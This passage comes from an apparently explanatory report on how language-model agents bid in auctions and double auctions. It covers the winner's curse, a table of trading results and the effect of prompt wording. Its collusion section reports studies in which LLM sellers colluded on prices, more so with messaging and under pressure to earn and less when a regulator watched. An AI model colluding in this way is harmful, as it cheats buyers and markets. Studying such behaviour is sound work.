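The earlier example of the winner's curse, in which an item is worth the sum of two numbers and each bidder sees only one, shows why. In equilibrium, each bidder bids twice their own number. Suppose instead that one bidder is naive and always bids his number plus $2.50. If the other bidder wins, she pays his number plus $2.50 for an item worth his number plus hers, so she profits when her number is above $2.50 and loses money when it is below.

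If she sees $2, her equilibrium bid is $4. She then wins whenever his number is below $1.50 and loses 50 cents each time she wins, so she would do better not to bid. If she sees $3, she should bid high enough to win every time, but her equilibrium bid of $6 loses the auction whenever his number is above $3.50.

In a second-price auction with private values and no budget limit, an agent doesn't need to learn how its rivals bid. In other auctions, an agent that computes the equilibrium perfectly may still need to learn how its rivals actually bid, and their bidding may change whenever one of them switches to a new model.

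### Markets where agents both buy and sell

In a double auction, buyers and sellers post prices at the same time, and a trade happens when a buyer offers at least what a seller asks. Many stock exchanges work this way. In 1962, the economist Vernon Smith found that small groups of people trading like this came close to the competitive price within a few rounds, although each knew only their own price limit.

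*An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs* (Jia and Yuan, 2024) reported that language models did not reach that equilibrium. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the test with newer models and a more realistic order book. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers had price limits from $0.75 to $3.25. At the competitive price of $2.00, six pairs would trade in each of five rounds. The table gives results for the first and last rounds, averaged over ten runs per model. Price spread is how far prices typically were from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

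| Traders | Trades | Share of possible gains achieved | Price spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 to 3.5 | 47% to 67% | 20.1% to 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 to 6.2 | 79% to 91% | 27.6% to 11.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 to 4.1 | 83% to 72% | 24.7% to 28.1% |
| People (1962) | 5 to 6 | Not available | 11.8% to 3.5% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini's market moved steadily towards the equilibrium, and its final prices were still about three times as spread out as those in human markets. GPT-5.4 did worst, achieving 36% of the possible gains in the fourth round.

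The agents failed to trade because they held out for a better price. Most of them improved on the best offer one cent at a time. GPT-5.4 agents mostly waited until the gap between the best bid and the best asking price was almost zero, so many rounds reached their limit of 300 turns before the agents could make profitable trades. Gemini's agents accepted a gap of about 50 cents, which helped them trade more often.

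A higher limit might have produced more trades. But if a user's agent raises its bid by one cent at a time all afternoon, someone else may get the item first, and the user won't benefit from an equilibrium that the market would have reached eventually.

The agents' behavior also depended on which side opened the market. If a GPT-5.4 seller opened, the first buyers almost always bid the most they could afford, which gave away their whole profit. They could have started lower and raised their bids later. When buyers opened, sellers made the corresponding mistake of offering the lowest price they could accept.

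This market differs from a pacing market, since nobody has a budget to spread over many purchases and each trader deals in one unit per round. Struski and colleagues' results bear on the third premise more generally, by showing that agents left to reason for themselves may not reach an equilibrium, even a simple one that people find easily. The format may matter too, since Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 captured nearly all the possible gains in Erdogan and colleagues' one-shot version when the models didn't know the traders' exact values and costs.

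### Collusion without an agreement

Bidders can also keep prices below the competitive level by colluding, even without communicating. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022) studied two simple learning programs that bid against each other many times. The programs colluded on low bids in first-price auctions but not in second-price ones. In a second-price auction, any bid above the rival's earns the same profit, so a program that tries a much higher bid gains nothing by lowering it again.

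*Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* tested several language models in repeated Dutch auctions, in which a platform posts payouts and each bidder decides when to accept. Because the bidders receive the money, they collude by holding out for more. Small groups obtained payouts above the competitive level without communicating, but the effect disappeared as the number of bidders grew. This fits the standard theory, in which a bidder who accepts early wins that round but may end the high payouts in later rounds. With more bidders, she has less to lose by accepting early because her share of those later payouts would have been smaller.

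In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers running on GPT-4.1 colluded significantly more when they could message one another. They colluded sooner and more strongly when pressured to earn more, and less when overseen by a regulator. Sellers running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet compromised with buyers more often than those running on GPT-4.1.

Struski and colleagues warn against treating high prices as proof of collusion. The average price in their GPT-5.4 mini markets was at least $2.13 in every round, although the competitive price was $2.00 and the traders could not send messages. Agents that are bad at reaching equilibrium can produce prices that look collusive. The experiment with messages is less open to this objection because it compared similar sellers with and without messaging. The Dutch auction result is more ambiguous, since adding bidders can push prices towards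 the competitive level even if nobody was colluding before.

Buying agents that colluded would bid low, saving their users money at the sellers' expense. Bidders that pace independently also bid below value, so the low revenue in the spectrum simulation isn't evidence of collusion. Bids that rise and fall together aren't evidence of it either, because agents running on the same model may react to the same information in the same way.

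### Stronger models and calculators

Most of the models in these experiments are well behind the best of late 2026, and newer models mostly avoid the errors in simple auctions. Most of the models in Dube's first-price test chose the exact best bid every time. Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in second-price auctions, and the models' average error was 3 cents.

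But one change of wording brought large errors back. The new prompt described the same second-price auction in terms of a "price to win", set by the highest bid from any other player. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still bid their exact values. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from zero to $8.70. In many of its plans, Sonnet 5 correctly derived the equilibrium bid for a first-price auction, although the auction was second-price.

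A calculator would not have prevented that mistake if Sonnet 5 had chosen which formula to run, because it would have correctly computed the first-price bid. The fix is to take that choice away from the model too, for instance by having platforms publish their pricing rules in a form that ordinary code can read. A budget adds little difficulty, because a pacing program can scale down the item's value before the calculator picks a bid from the menu.

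Common values are harder to handle. Even GPT-5 mini made sizeable errors with them in the tests of the winner's curse. A calculator could apply the right correction, but only if someone told it how accurate each bidder's information was and how the rivals would bid.

In the double auction, GPT-5.4's agents passed up profitable offers because they chose to wait for better ones, not because they got the arithmetic wrong. A user could have ordinary code accept any profitable offer once a round is half over, but if the other side's agents learned of this rule, they would have a reason to hold back serious offers until then.
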